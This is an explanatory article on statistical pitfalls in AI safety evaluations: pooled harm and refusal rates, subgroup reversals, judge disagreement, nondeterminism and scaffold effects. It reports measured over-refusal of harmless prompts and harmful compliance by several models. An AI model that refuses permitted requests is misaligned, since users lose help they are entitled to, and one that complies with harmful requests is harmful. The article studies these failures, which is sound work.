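*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a real case involving stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions. After a stage of safety training, the model declined many more of these questions, which by itself cut the share of questions with a stereotyped answer by 9.56 percentage points. Among the questions it still answered, stereotyped answers became slightly more common, which added back 0.445 points. The rate across all questions therefore fell by about 9 points,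 hiding the rise among answered questions. That rise may be partly noise, since its contribution reached 0.27 points in one of the control runs.

Some measures need a restricted denominator. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) measured how often a model that refuses a harmful request gives in when the user applies pressure, so only the requests that it refused at first can count. But two versions refuse different requests, and the version that refuses more may have harder cases in its denominator. The study therefore compared the versions only on requests that both had refused, which gives them the same denominator but excludes the requests on which they first differed.

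If a provider labels a random sample of real conversations each month, each subgroup's share of the sample depends on who uses the product and what they ask. A rise in the harm rate after a new release could mean that the model got worse or that the release attracted more people who test its limits. The unadjusted rate is still the right one for estimating how many harmful answers users receive.

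The simplest remedy is to run the old version on the new prompts, which gives each subgroup the same weight in both results. If the old version is no longer available, the evaluator can standardise the results instead. Standardisation needs enough prompts of every kind in both tests, and it corrects only for the subgroups the evaluator defined. If the 400 extra adversarial prompts in the example were also harder than the original 100, standardising by "plain" and "adversarial" wouldn't correct for the difference in difficulty.

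### When subgroups move in opposite directions

If each subgroup has the same weight in both evaluations, pooling can't reverse a change that all the subgroups share, but it can still hide a loss in one subgroup behind a gain in another. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) looked for this in the open-weight models Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained each model to avoid gender bias and then tested whether its answers about other attributes, such as age or religion, had changed.

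The test was BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one example, parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the question is who is a good teacher. Half the questions are ambiguous like this one, and the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The other half add a fact that settles the question, such as the teachers' experience and reviews.

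Accuracy pooled over both kinds of question improved for every attribute in all three models, but accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell in all three.

| Accuracy on physical appearance | Ambiguous questions | Questions with enough information | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.77% → 77.75% | 47.33% → 72.46% | 68.66% → 75.11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.60% → 43.26% | 67.95% → 88.20% | 62.76% → 65.74% |
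| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.07% → 85.66% | 66.88% → 75.63% | 77.47% → 80.65% |

Since "nobody can tell" is always the right answer to an ambiguous question, the drops mean that the trained models more often picked a person without evidence. Llama also lost 5.63 points on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and 3.98 points on those about disability. None of these drops are visible in the pooled figures.

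Paraschou and colleagues relate the result to Simpson's paradox, but it isn't a reversal in the strict sense, because accuracy on the two kinds of question moved in opposite directions. The larger change outweighed the smaller one, which depends on BBQ's even split between the two kinds. If about 59% or more of the questions on physical appearance had been ambiguous, Llama's pooled accuracy would have fallen.

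Invalid answers also affected the Mistral figures. Before the training, Mistral failed to give a valid answer to 105 of the 1,576 questions on physical appearance; afterwards it failed on only one. The accuracy figures apparently leave invalid answers out, which slightly changed the mix of questions and reduced the pooled improvement by about 0.6 points. Counting every invalid answer as wrong would have a larger effect, but accuracy on ambiguous questions would still drop by about 7.6 points, instead of 11.0. Llama, which nearly always gave a valid answer, had a larger drop.

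The statistical tests compare each model's answers question by question before and after training. Their results need some caution because the table for Qwen prints a p-value of 1.611, which is impossible. The evaluation also used the same benchmark as the training, so the pattern might not appear on other benchmarks.

Opposite changes in harm rates can also cancel out when subgroups are pooled. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) gave 600 public prompts to six models, including OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and the later gpt-5. From gpt-4.1 to gpt-5, the harm rate fell from 17.2% to 14.0% on harmful prompts but rose from 6.3% to 8.3% on safe ones. The overall rate fell only from 11.5% to 11.0%, so gpt-5 looks slightly safer and the increase on safe prompts is hidden.

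Harmful prompts made up about 48% of this set. If they had made up less than about 38%, gpt-5 would have had the higher overall rate. Ordinary users presumably send a much smaller share of harmful prompts than that, although their safe prompts are also less likely to sound dangerous than the ones in this set. The comparison is fragile because gpt-5 gave only about nine fewer harmful answers on harmful prompts and six more on safe ones, and because the judge was a GPT-5 model that sometimes labelled accurate historical answers as violent.

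When subgroups move in opposite directions, splitting a difference into a part due to subgroup weights and a part due to behaviour also becomes less reliable. The behaviour part can be negative with the old mix of subgroups and positive with the new one. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in a standard method for explaining differences between groups, such as the difference between two hospitals' death rates. They found that the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusion even without small samples or badly fitting models. An evaluator should therefore calculate the split both ways, and report the subgroup rates if the two results conflict.

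More is known about how often subgroup weights matter in capability tests than in safety tests. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compared 15 open-weight models and found that 29.5% of all pairs swapped order between science questions and questions on art and sports. It found that a model's average accuracy varied by 3.39 points across four ways of drawing a 1,000-question English test set. Pooling across models can also hide opposite movements, such as when a change of scaffold raises some models' rates and lowers others'.

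### An audit of 21 models

Al Hasan and Biswas tried to correct for composition in their audit of open-weight models. They collected more than 7.1 million answers to prompts from OR-Bench, XSTest, ToxiGen and BOLD. ToxiGen has roughly equal numbers of toxic and harmless statements about demographic groups, and BOLD has harmless openings taken from Wikipedia.

Their adjustment is a form of standardisation. A model may refuse more prompts about one group than about another simply because more of that group's prompts are toxic. They therefore calculated each group's refusal rates on toxic and harmless prompts separately, and combined them using the toxic share of the whole benchmark. The gap between the raw rate and the adjusted rate shows how much composition contributed. It follows from their definitions that:

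gap = (toxic share in the group − toxic share overall) × (refusal rate on toxic prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts)

The largest reported gaps are 1.16 points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 points for Teuken-7B, a European model. The detailed ToxiGen results match the first figure but show no gap above 0.88 points for Teuken-7B. Composition had little effect whichever Teuken-7B figure is right. Refusal rates on harmless ToxiGen prompts ranged from under 1% to 50% between models, and most gaps were below half a point.

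This follows from the formula, whose first factor is usually close to zero because ToxiGen is almost perfectly balanced, with 125,672 toxic and 125,279 harmless prompts. If 52% of a group's prompts are toxic instead of 50%, and the model refuses toxic prompts 50 percentage points more often than harmless ones, the gap is one point. The gap reflects only the mix of prompts, so it can't show whether a model treats the group differently, although the table describes a positive gap as over-protection. The mix also can't explain the differences between models in this audit, because they all received the same prompts.

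Pooling could hide harmful answers in a less balanced set such as OR-Bench, where only 655 of the 81,014 prompts are toxic. DeepSeek-R1-7B gave harmful answers to 29.71% of the toxic prompts, but these would add only about 0.24 percentage points to a harm rate over the whole set. Al Hasan and Biswas avoid this problem by reporting rates on toxic and harmless prompts separately.

#### Over-refusal and harmful compliance

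The audit's near-zero correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032) fits the OR-Bench results, and it depends heavily on one model. Without Airavata-7B, which did badly on both measures, the correlation on OR-Bench is about −0.38, so models that refused more harmless prompts tended to give fewer harmful answers. On ToxiGen it is about +0.72 with Airavata included. (Their table lists 22 models, although the text speaks of 21.)

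The audit therefore doesn't establish that the two are independent in general. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) provides better evidence. It tested 72 models on instructions to a care robot and also found almost no relationship between violation rate and over-refusal. It used a rank correlation (−0.099), which is less sensitive to a single extreme model. Evidently, the relationship found in one test is a poor guide to the relationship in another.

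#### Demographic groups

Pooled rates hid large differences between demographic groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of all harmless ToxiGen prompts, but 16.32% of those about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos. Airavata gave harmful answers to 4.22% of toxic prompts overall, but the rate ranged from 2.58% for prompts about Asian people to 8.99% for prompts about people with mental disabilities.

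In Al Hasan and Biswas's results, protection was uneven across groups, and which group fared worst depended on the model. A disability group clearly had the highest rate of harmful answers only for Airavata. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, the rate was highest for prompts about Jewish people (0.59%) and lowest for the two disability groups (0.05% and 0.08%). These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that models generally protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups.

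#### Stability within model families

They also conclude that refusal and compliance are stable within model families, so one snapshot represents its family reasonably well. This looks right for Qwen, where three generations refused 3.24%, 2.67% and 3.32% of harmless ToxiGen prompts. For Llama, they cite a modest increase from 6.62% to 8.61% but leave out the generation in between, which refused 17.08%. The differences between the two families also weren't statistically significant (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance).

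The Llama results also show how the choice of weights affects a comparison between real versions. The last two rows below pool the published over-refusal rates in two ways.

| Prompts | Number of harmless prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 7,201 | 8.87% | 2.80% | 0.53% |
| OR-Bench | 80,359 | 10.38% | 11.12% | 3.67% |
| ToxiGen | 125,279 | 6.62% | 17.08% | 8.61% |
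| XSTest | 250 | 9.78% | 4.22% | 3.78% |
| Pooled, each prompt counts equally | | 8.1% | 14.3% | 6.5% |
| Pooled, each benchmark counts equally | | 8.9% | 8.8% | 4.1% |

From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the pooled over-refusal rate rose by three quarters or didn't change, depending on how the benchmarks are weighted. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, over-refusal fell on every benchmark, so the pooled rate falls under any fixed set of weights.

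The XSTest row probably has the wrong denominator. A rate of 4.22% is impossible with 250 harmless prompts, but it matches 19 refusals out of all 450 prompts in XSTest. If those 19 were all refusals of harmless prompts, the correct rate is 7.6%. Llama 2's rate would be 17.6%, and the average over benchmarks would fall from 10.9% to about 9.7% between the two versions. The two ways of pooling would then show opposite changes in over-refusal.

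#### Two judges

Two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, judged the answers. The over-refusal rates from their labels agreed almost perfectly across models and benchmarks (r = 0.990), but the harmful-compliance rates agreed much less closely (r = 0.356). On ToxiGen, Llama-3.3-70B labelled Llama-3.1-8B's answers harmful for 0.11% of toxic prompts, and Qwen-2.5-32B did so for 1.12%. The two judges disagreed mostly on answers that gave some help along with a disclaimer.

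To find out which judge was better, one of the two researchers labeled 50 XSTest answers on which the judges reportedly disagreed. The human label matched the Llama judge in 47 cases and the Qwen judge in 41. But the judges can't have disagreed on all 50, because both matched the human label in at least 38. The check is therefore weak evidence about which judge is right when they differ. The low rates of harmful compliance in the demographic comparison all come from the Llama judge, and the Qwen judge might have ranked the groups differently.

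### What a binary label hides

Harmful answers can also be divided into subgroups by severity. A harm rate counts a mildly offensive joke and a detailed guide to violence as one harmful answer each, so two model versions with the same rate may differ greatly in how severe their harmful answers are.

Hu, Wei and Atluri at Microsoft had people label the severity of 1,250 prompts and of the answers gpt-4 or gpt-5.1 gave. The scale had four levels, from safe to high, and covered hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. The labelers found 141 harmful answers (11.28%), of which 95 were low in severity, 39 medium and 7 high.

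| What counts as harmful | Number of answers | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low severity or worse | 141 | 11.3% |
| Medium severity or worse | 46 | 3.7% |
| High severity only | 7 | 0.6% |

If a new version turned all 95 low-severity answers into high-severity ones, the headline rate would remain 11.3% while the rate of high-severity answers rose from 0.6% to 8.2%. Reporting the rate at each severity threshold would show this change. A single average severity score would be shorter, but it requires deciding how many mild answers are as bad as one severe answer.

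The answer was less severe than its prompt in 61% of cases and more severe in 3.2% (40 cases). Of those 40, 32 started from a safe prompt. For example, someone wrote that the thumbscrew was a torture instrument, and the model explained in detail how it crushed the fingers. An evaluation that used only harmful prompts would have missed these 32 answers.

An answer can be rated severe on this scale without being dangerous. One answer got the highest rating for sexual content because it gave detailed instructions about bondage equipment, although much of it was safety advice, such as using handcuffs with a quick-release lever. A developer could lower the rate of "high-severity" answers by removing such advice, which probably wouldn't make anyone safer.

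The study also includes a real example of standardisation. The two models received different prompts, 289 for gpt-4 and 961 for gpt-5.1, so Hu and colleagues adjusted the harm rates for prompt severity, which gave 11.79% and 11.24%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.73 to +5.14 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a sizeable advantage for either model.

### Noise in small subgroups

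Breaking a rate down by subgroup leaves fewer prompts in each. Suppose a prompt set has 40 prompts about self-harm and the model gives 2 harmful answers, a rate of 5%. The textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval gives −1.8% to 11.8%, which is absurd, because a rate can't be negative. Wilson's method, which Hu and colleagues use, works better for small counts. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of prompts and z = 1.96, the interval is:

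[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With 2 harmful answers in 40, the observed rate is 5% and the interval runs from 1.4% to 16.5%, so the true rate could plausibly be a third of the observed one or three times as high. With 20 in 400, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to between 3.3% and 7.6%. One more harmful answer among the 40 would raise the rate to 7.5%, which could easily be mistaken for a trend in a table that shows percentages without counts.

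The problem gets worse when someone picks out the worst subgroup. Suppose a prompt set has 20 subgroups of 40 prompts each, and the model's true harm rate is 5% in all of them. Each subgroup would have 2 harmful answers on average, but there is a 95% probability that at least one would have 4 or more by chance, a rate of at least 10%.

A developer might then train the model on that subgroup's topic and test it again with 40 new prompts. Even if the training did nothing, the expected rate in the second test is 5%, so the problem will seem to have halved. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The subgroup ranked worst in the first test partly by chance, and chance is unlikely to raise its rate as much again. The best subgroup will tend to look worse in the second test for the same reason.

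Real differences between subgroups weaken this effect but don't remove it. The effect also depends on what the developer changes in the retest. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, repeating the original 40 prompts will reproduce the original result, because chance affected only which prompts were chosen. To check whether the training worked, the developer should test the old and new versions on the same fresh prompts, and use the first test only to choose which subgroup to examine.

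## Repeated runs of the same model on the same prompts

When the same prompts are sent to the same model snapshot twice, some answers will usually get a different label the second time. The overall harm rate may still barely change, because answers that become harmful in the second run can offset those that become harmless.

### Five seeds at four temperatures

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters gave answers that were labelled differently when the same request was repeated. The 876 harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench and were undisguised. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). The judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. A request "flips" if its answers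 don't all get the same label.

| Prompts that flipped | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Average | 7.8% | 13.9% | 16.8% | 19.4% | 24.9% |

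The last column is higher partly because it covers more answers. If a prompt has a 5% chance of getting an unusual label on each try, it has a 23% chance of flipping in five runs and a 64% chance in 20. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs therefore aren't comparable.

The flip rate also depends on how the evaluator treats partial help. Over all 20 answers, the rate falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial help counts as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal.

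Answers to requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. On 89.3% of these 112 prompts, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label. This happened on none of the 15 self-harm prompts. The category figures don't quite match the study's totals, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages. A prompt set without copyright requests would probably have had a noticeably lower flip rate.

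Larsen also found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B had the same label as the majority of the model's 20 answers to the same prompt 92.5% of the time. When compared only with the five answers at the same temperature, a single answer matched the majority 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. This part of the study used a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B.

The majority label, which Larsen calls "ground truth", is only the label that one judge gave most often. The single answer is one of the 20, so the 92.5% is the average share of answers with the most common label. With Claude as the judge, that share was between 93.8% and 96.5% for the four models.

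### How much of the flipping was the judge's

Claude labeled the answers at its default temperature of 1, so it could give different labels to the same text. To measure this, Larsen looked at prompts for which a model's five answers at temperature 0 were identical, character for character. Claude gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and on 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Those nine are among the 81 prompts on which Qwen 2.5 flipped at temperature 0. Nine is the minimum number of flips Claude caused, because its verdicts could also have varied on prompts whose answers weren't identical. If they varied equally often on all 876 prompts, Claude alone would have caused about 51 flips, more than half of the total. For Llama, the same calculation gives one or two flips out of about 45. Larsen couldn't run this check on the other two models, so nobody knows how much of Qwen 3's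 12% came from Claude's verdicts.

The judge's random sampling doesn't explain most of Llama's flips at higher temperatures either. With the Llama judge, which ran at temperature 0, the flip rate over the 20 answers was 32%, compared with 27.3% with Claude as the judge. When Larsen kept only the answers on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for Llama and Qwen 2.5 together fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. That drop doesn't measure the judges' errors, because judges tend to disagree on borderline answers, which are also where a model is most likely to change its behaviour.

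### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers

At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers on only 17.6% of Larsen's prompts. The seed should make no difference at this setting, because it involves no random draw.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1.

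Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The usual software adds the same numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, which can change the rounding. The same request can therefore get slightly different token probabilities at different times. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one ranks first, and everything after that token may change too.

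Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to describe the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said he was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

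Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, found that this effect can also change a label. He asked Gemma 4 31B whether documents about medical devices met regulatory requirements, and sent 70 prompts five times each from eight concurrent senders. With batch-independent software, each prompt's five outputs were identical. Without it, the text varied on 58 prompts and the label on five. The batch-independent software took 18% longer.

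In addition to batch size, the number and type of graphics processors affect answers, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The problem was worst in reasoning models, where a small rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of thought. Users of a hosted model can't control the batch size or the hardware. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that token probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fluctuated between identical requests, each containing only the letter "x", sent over two weeks.

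### When flips cancel out

The refusal rate can stay fairly stable even when many individual labels change between runs, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose 4 of 100 labels change, each equally likely to go from refusal to answer or the other way. The refusal rate will typically move by about √4 / 100, or 2 percentage points. With more prompts, the rate is steadier even if the same share of labels changes. If 40 of 1,000 labels change, it will typically move by about √40 / 1,000, or 0.6 percentage points.

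In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran four open-weight models on the same prompts at temperature 0. Between runs, 12% to 58% of the answers were identical, but only 1.0% to 4.3% of the labels changed, and these changes largely cancelled out. The main measure, the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests minus the rate on 100 harmless ones, moved by 1 to 6 percentage points across four to eight repeats per model. Six points is about what chance would produce with so few prompts, but it could easily be mistaken for an improvement between two versions of a model.

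Larsen's larger prompt set should give a steadier rate. At temperature 1, 24% of the prompts flipped for Llama 3.1 8B, but on average 92.6% of the five answers to a prompt had the most common label. Even with that many flips, the refusal rate over 876 prompts would vary between runs with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point if chance affects each answer independently.

### What extra answers can and can't fix

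How much an evaluator gains from repeated sampling depends on how the risk is spread over the prompts. Let μ be the average probability of a harmful answer and σ² the variance of that probability between prompts. For n prompts with m answers each, *Beyond the Singular* (2025) splits the variance of the measured rate into two parts:

Var(rate) = σ²/n + (μ − μ² − σ²)/(nm)

The first part comes from the choice of prompts, and the second comes from chance in the answers. Adding prompts shrinks both parts, but adding answers per prompt shrinks only the second.

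The table applies the formula to 200 prompts with an average risk of 10%. The first two result columns give the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true rate for the population the prompts came from. The last column gives the standard deviation of the measured rate across reruns of the same 200 prompts.

| How the risk is spread | Standard error, one answer each | Standard error, five answers each | Variation between reruns, one answer each |
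|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every prompt | 2.1 points | 0.95 points | 2.1 points |
| 50% on 40 prompts, none on the rest | 2.1 points | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
| 100% on 20 prompts, none on the rest | 2.1 points | 2.1 points | 0 |

In the last row, every rerun gives exactly 10%, but another 200 prompts of the same kind could easily have given 8% or 12%. An evaluator who saw only the reruns might think the rate is more precise than it is.

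Two answers per prompt are enough to estimate which case applies. The two labels would differ on about 18% of prompts in the first row, 10% in the second and none in the third. Half the share of prompts with differing labels is an estimate of the within-prompt variance, μ − μ² − σ².

The extra answers also make it easy to calculate the wrong standard error. Treating 200 × 5 answers as 1,000 independent observations gives 0.95 points in all three rows, less than half the correct figure in the last row. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns against this and recommends averaging the answers to each question first. In one of its examples, where the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

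An evaluator also can't learn how a model would respond at one temperature by collecting more answers at another. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats temperature, model and scoring method as fixed choices whose effects don't average out, no matter how many times the evaluator repeats the same test.

### Frontier models in 2026

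Users can't set the temperature on many current models. In a catalogue of 205 models, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) counted 33 without temperature control, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onward. Another 25 didn't accept a seed.

Some services accept a temperature setting and ignore it. OpenAI rejects requests that set a temperature for its GPT-5 models, but *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, accepted one and returned a normal answer. A researcher could easily believe that the model had run at temperature 0. Zhang and colleagues report that they ran their judge, GPT-5 mini, at temperature 0. If the setting had no effect, some of their changed labels may be due to randomness in the judge's output.

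The most detailed repeat runs on frontier models come from Suzuki, who sent his 70 prompts to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in October 2026. He ran each prompt through two services, five times a day for two days. The label changed on at least one prompt in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and service. Within the first day, it changed on 6 prompts through one service and 10 through the other for GPT-6 Astra, and on 11 and 10 for Claude Opus 5.5.

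Gemini 3.8 Flash's labels never changed within a day, but one or two changed between the test days, even though the model name stayed the same. An evaluator who repeated the test only on the same afternoon would have missed this. Reducing the models' reasoning raised the number of prompts with changing labels in seven of the eight cases where Suzuki could try it.

Suzuki asked models to judge whether long documents met a requirement, which leaves more room for doubt than deciding whether to refuse most requests that are plainly harmful. His results show that current frontier models can give different labels when the same request is repeated, but they don't show how often refusals vary.

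There is less direct evidence on refusals. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), Claude models behaved consistently 87% to 89% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 75% of the time. The test included a difficulty level at which models refused 57% of requests, so it probably produced more inconsistency than blunt requests would. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) repeatedly asked GPT-5.1 Chat to score the reliability of a pseudoscientific claim. The model refused in 6 of 20 runs in one round of tests and in 3 of 20 in another, all supposedly at temperature 0. The difference between the rounds is well within chance, but the model was inconsistent within each round.

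### Are three answers per prompt enough?

Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt, because the majority label of three Llama answers agreed with the majority of all 20 in 95.1% of cases. With ten answers, agreement rose to 97.8%. Larsen also recommends adjusting the number by temperature, with one answer at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, and more at higher ones. At temperature 1, three answers agreed with the five-answer majority only 94.8% of the time.

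Keeping only the majority label from repeated runs is sensible for someone who needs one label per prompt, such as a developer deciding which failures to fix, but it is a bad way to estimate a harm rate. Suppose every prompt has a 10% chance of a harmful answer and is run three times. The chance that at least two of the three answers are harmful is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, so the evaluator would report a harm rate of 2.8% instead of 10%. Averaging all the labels avoids this error.

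Collecting three answers per prompt may also be a poor use of the budget. In the middle row of the table above, three answers to each of 200 prompts give a standard error of about 1.7 points. One answer to each of 600 prompts costs the same to run and gives a standard error of about 1.2 points. For a fixed number of answers, using more prompts is always at least as good as repeating them for estimating the average over the population. But good prompts can be expensive to write, and repeated answers are the only way to learn how much a rate varies between reruns. Repeated answers are also necessary for measuring an at-least-once rate. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of models that use tools, found that extra runs exposed more failures in every model.

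Evaluators who can't repeat every prompt should choose the ones to repeat at random. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sent 7,664 prompts once to each of six models, then drew four new answers to harmless prompts that the model had refused. This is an efficient way to find refusals that a second try might reverse, but using it to correct the over-refusal rate would give too low a figure, because it misses harmless prompts that the model answered the first time but would refuse on another run.

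## Experiments that change the prompts, the answer format or the scaffold

Repeated runs show how much a rate varies when nobody changes anything on purpose. To measure the effect of one part of the pipeline, an experimenter can keep the model fixed, change only that part, and check whether the rate moves by more than it does between reruns.

In late 2024, government testing institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore gave the same model the same maths problems with the same style of prompt, and unexpectedly got different scores. They traced the discrepancy to how their software read the answers and how much text it let the model write. David Gringras recounts the episode in a 2026 blog post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. He set out to learn whether safety scores are as sensitive to such details.

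### Six models and three scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested the February 2026 versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. Each model received the same 2,617 safety questions directly and through three scaffolds. After some exclusions, the October revision analyses 60,112 scored answers.

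The questions came from four sources:

- BBQ supplied 800 multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes.
- TruthfulQA supplied 817 multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions.
- A sycophancy test supplied 500 multiple-choice questions in which the user's views suggest which answer would please them. A model passes if it picks the other answer.
- XSTest and OR-Bench together supplied 375 harmless requests that the model should answer and 125 harmful ones that it should refuse.

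Only the last group measures refusals, so the pooled "safety score" is the share of desired answers on this mix, not a harm rate.

The simplest scaffold, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and actions for up to five rounds. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model checks the first copy's answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first copy then revises the answer. Map-reduce splits a task into sub-questions, answers them in separate calls to the model, and combines the results in a final call.

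Gringras publicly registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before he collected the data, so that he couldn't choose an analysis to suit the results. He also fixed a margin of ±2 percentage points, the smallest difference he thought could plausibly affect a deployment decision. He would call a scaffold equivalent to direct use if the 90% confidence interval for its effect lay entirely inside that margin. He reported that three of his five directional predictions failed.

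### Effects that cancel out

By this standard, ReAct and the critic were equivalent to direct use, while map-reduce lowered the pooled score by 7.3 points, or one extra bad answer for about every 14 questions. The results were less consistent across the separate benchmarks.

| Change from direct use, in points | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.21 | −7.55 | −8.31 |
| Sycophancy test | +0.28 | +2.06 | +0.24 |
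| TruthfulQA | +0.63 | +4.13 | −19.35 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.24 | −0.48 | +6.68 |
| Pooled | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Only four of the 12 separate effects meet the test for equivalence, three for ReAct and one for the critic. The critic was called "equivalent" overall, but its pooled effect is small because a large loss on BBQ offset gains elsewhere. On BBQ questions that contain enough information to answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% with the critic.

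The map-reduce figure also depends on the number of questions in each benchmark. If every benchmark counted equally, the loss would be about 5.2 points.

Even the gain on XSTest and OR-Bench combines fewer refusals of harmless prompts with fewer refusals of harmful ones. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2's over-refusal rate fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, but Llama 4's refusal rate on harmful requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%. Because there are three times as many harmless prompts as harmful ones, the combined score tends to rise when a model becomes more willing to answer.

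#### Trying other ways to analyse the answers

Analysts have to make further choices after collecting the answers. A specification curve reruns the analysis under many combinations of defensible choices and shows all the results. Gringras varied which benchmarks and models to include, and whether to leave out answers that the software couldn't read or count them as unsafe. Map-reduce lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18 combinations, with odds ratios between 0.51 and 0.73, where 1 would mean no effect.

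The size of the effect still depended on these choices. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Opus lost 14.7 points under map-reduce if unreadable answers counted as unsafe, and 10.7 if they were excluded. In a broader set of 384 specifications, 91% of the 256 that included map-reduce showed a statistically significant loss.

A specification curve covers only the choices the analyst thought to vary, and it can't correct a mistake that all the specifications share. While testing ready-made agent frameworks, Gringras found a gap of 48 points between two of them. His software had read the pronoun "I" as the letter of an answer option, which penalised the framework that tended to give longer replies. Fixing this reduced the gap to 15 points. The specification curve did not reveal the error, and he found it only by reading the raw answers.

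Even a sensible rule for extracting answers can change a score more than most scaffolds do. Llama 4 often reasons at length before answering, and taking the last option letter in its response as the answer raised its BBQ accuracy from 76.7% to 93.0%.

### How map-reduce changed the test

Map-reduce often dropped the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question. For example, a BBQ question might ask which of two teachers is better, with "there isn't enough information" as a third option. One call might be asked what makes a good teacher, and another what the passage says about each person, but neither would see the three options. The final call would see the original question again, along with the other calls' answers, which might already favour one teacher.

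Gringras recorded the input to each call in a sample of runs. Markers of answer options appeared in only 8 of the 423 calls that answered sub-questions, or about 2%. Around half of the original questions had no answer options, so the share was nearer 4% among calls from questions that did.

He then ran a variant that gave the options to each of these calls. Each model answered the same 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA under all three conditions.

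| Safe answers out of 200 | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, the options recovered about 60% of the loss. The estimates for individual models are imprecise; the 95% interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 4% to 67%. The variant also included an instruction to take the options into account, which may explain part of the recovery. The remaining loss could have several causes.

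Longer reasoning is probably not part of why map-reduce lowers scores. In another test, Gringras asked models to reason step by step without splitting the question. Their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, whereas map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points on the same questions.

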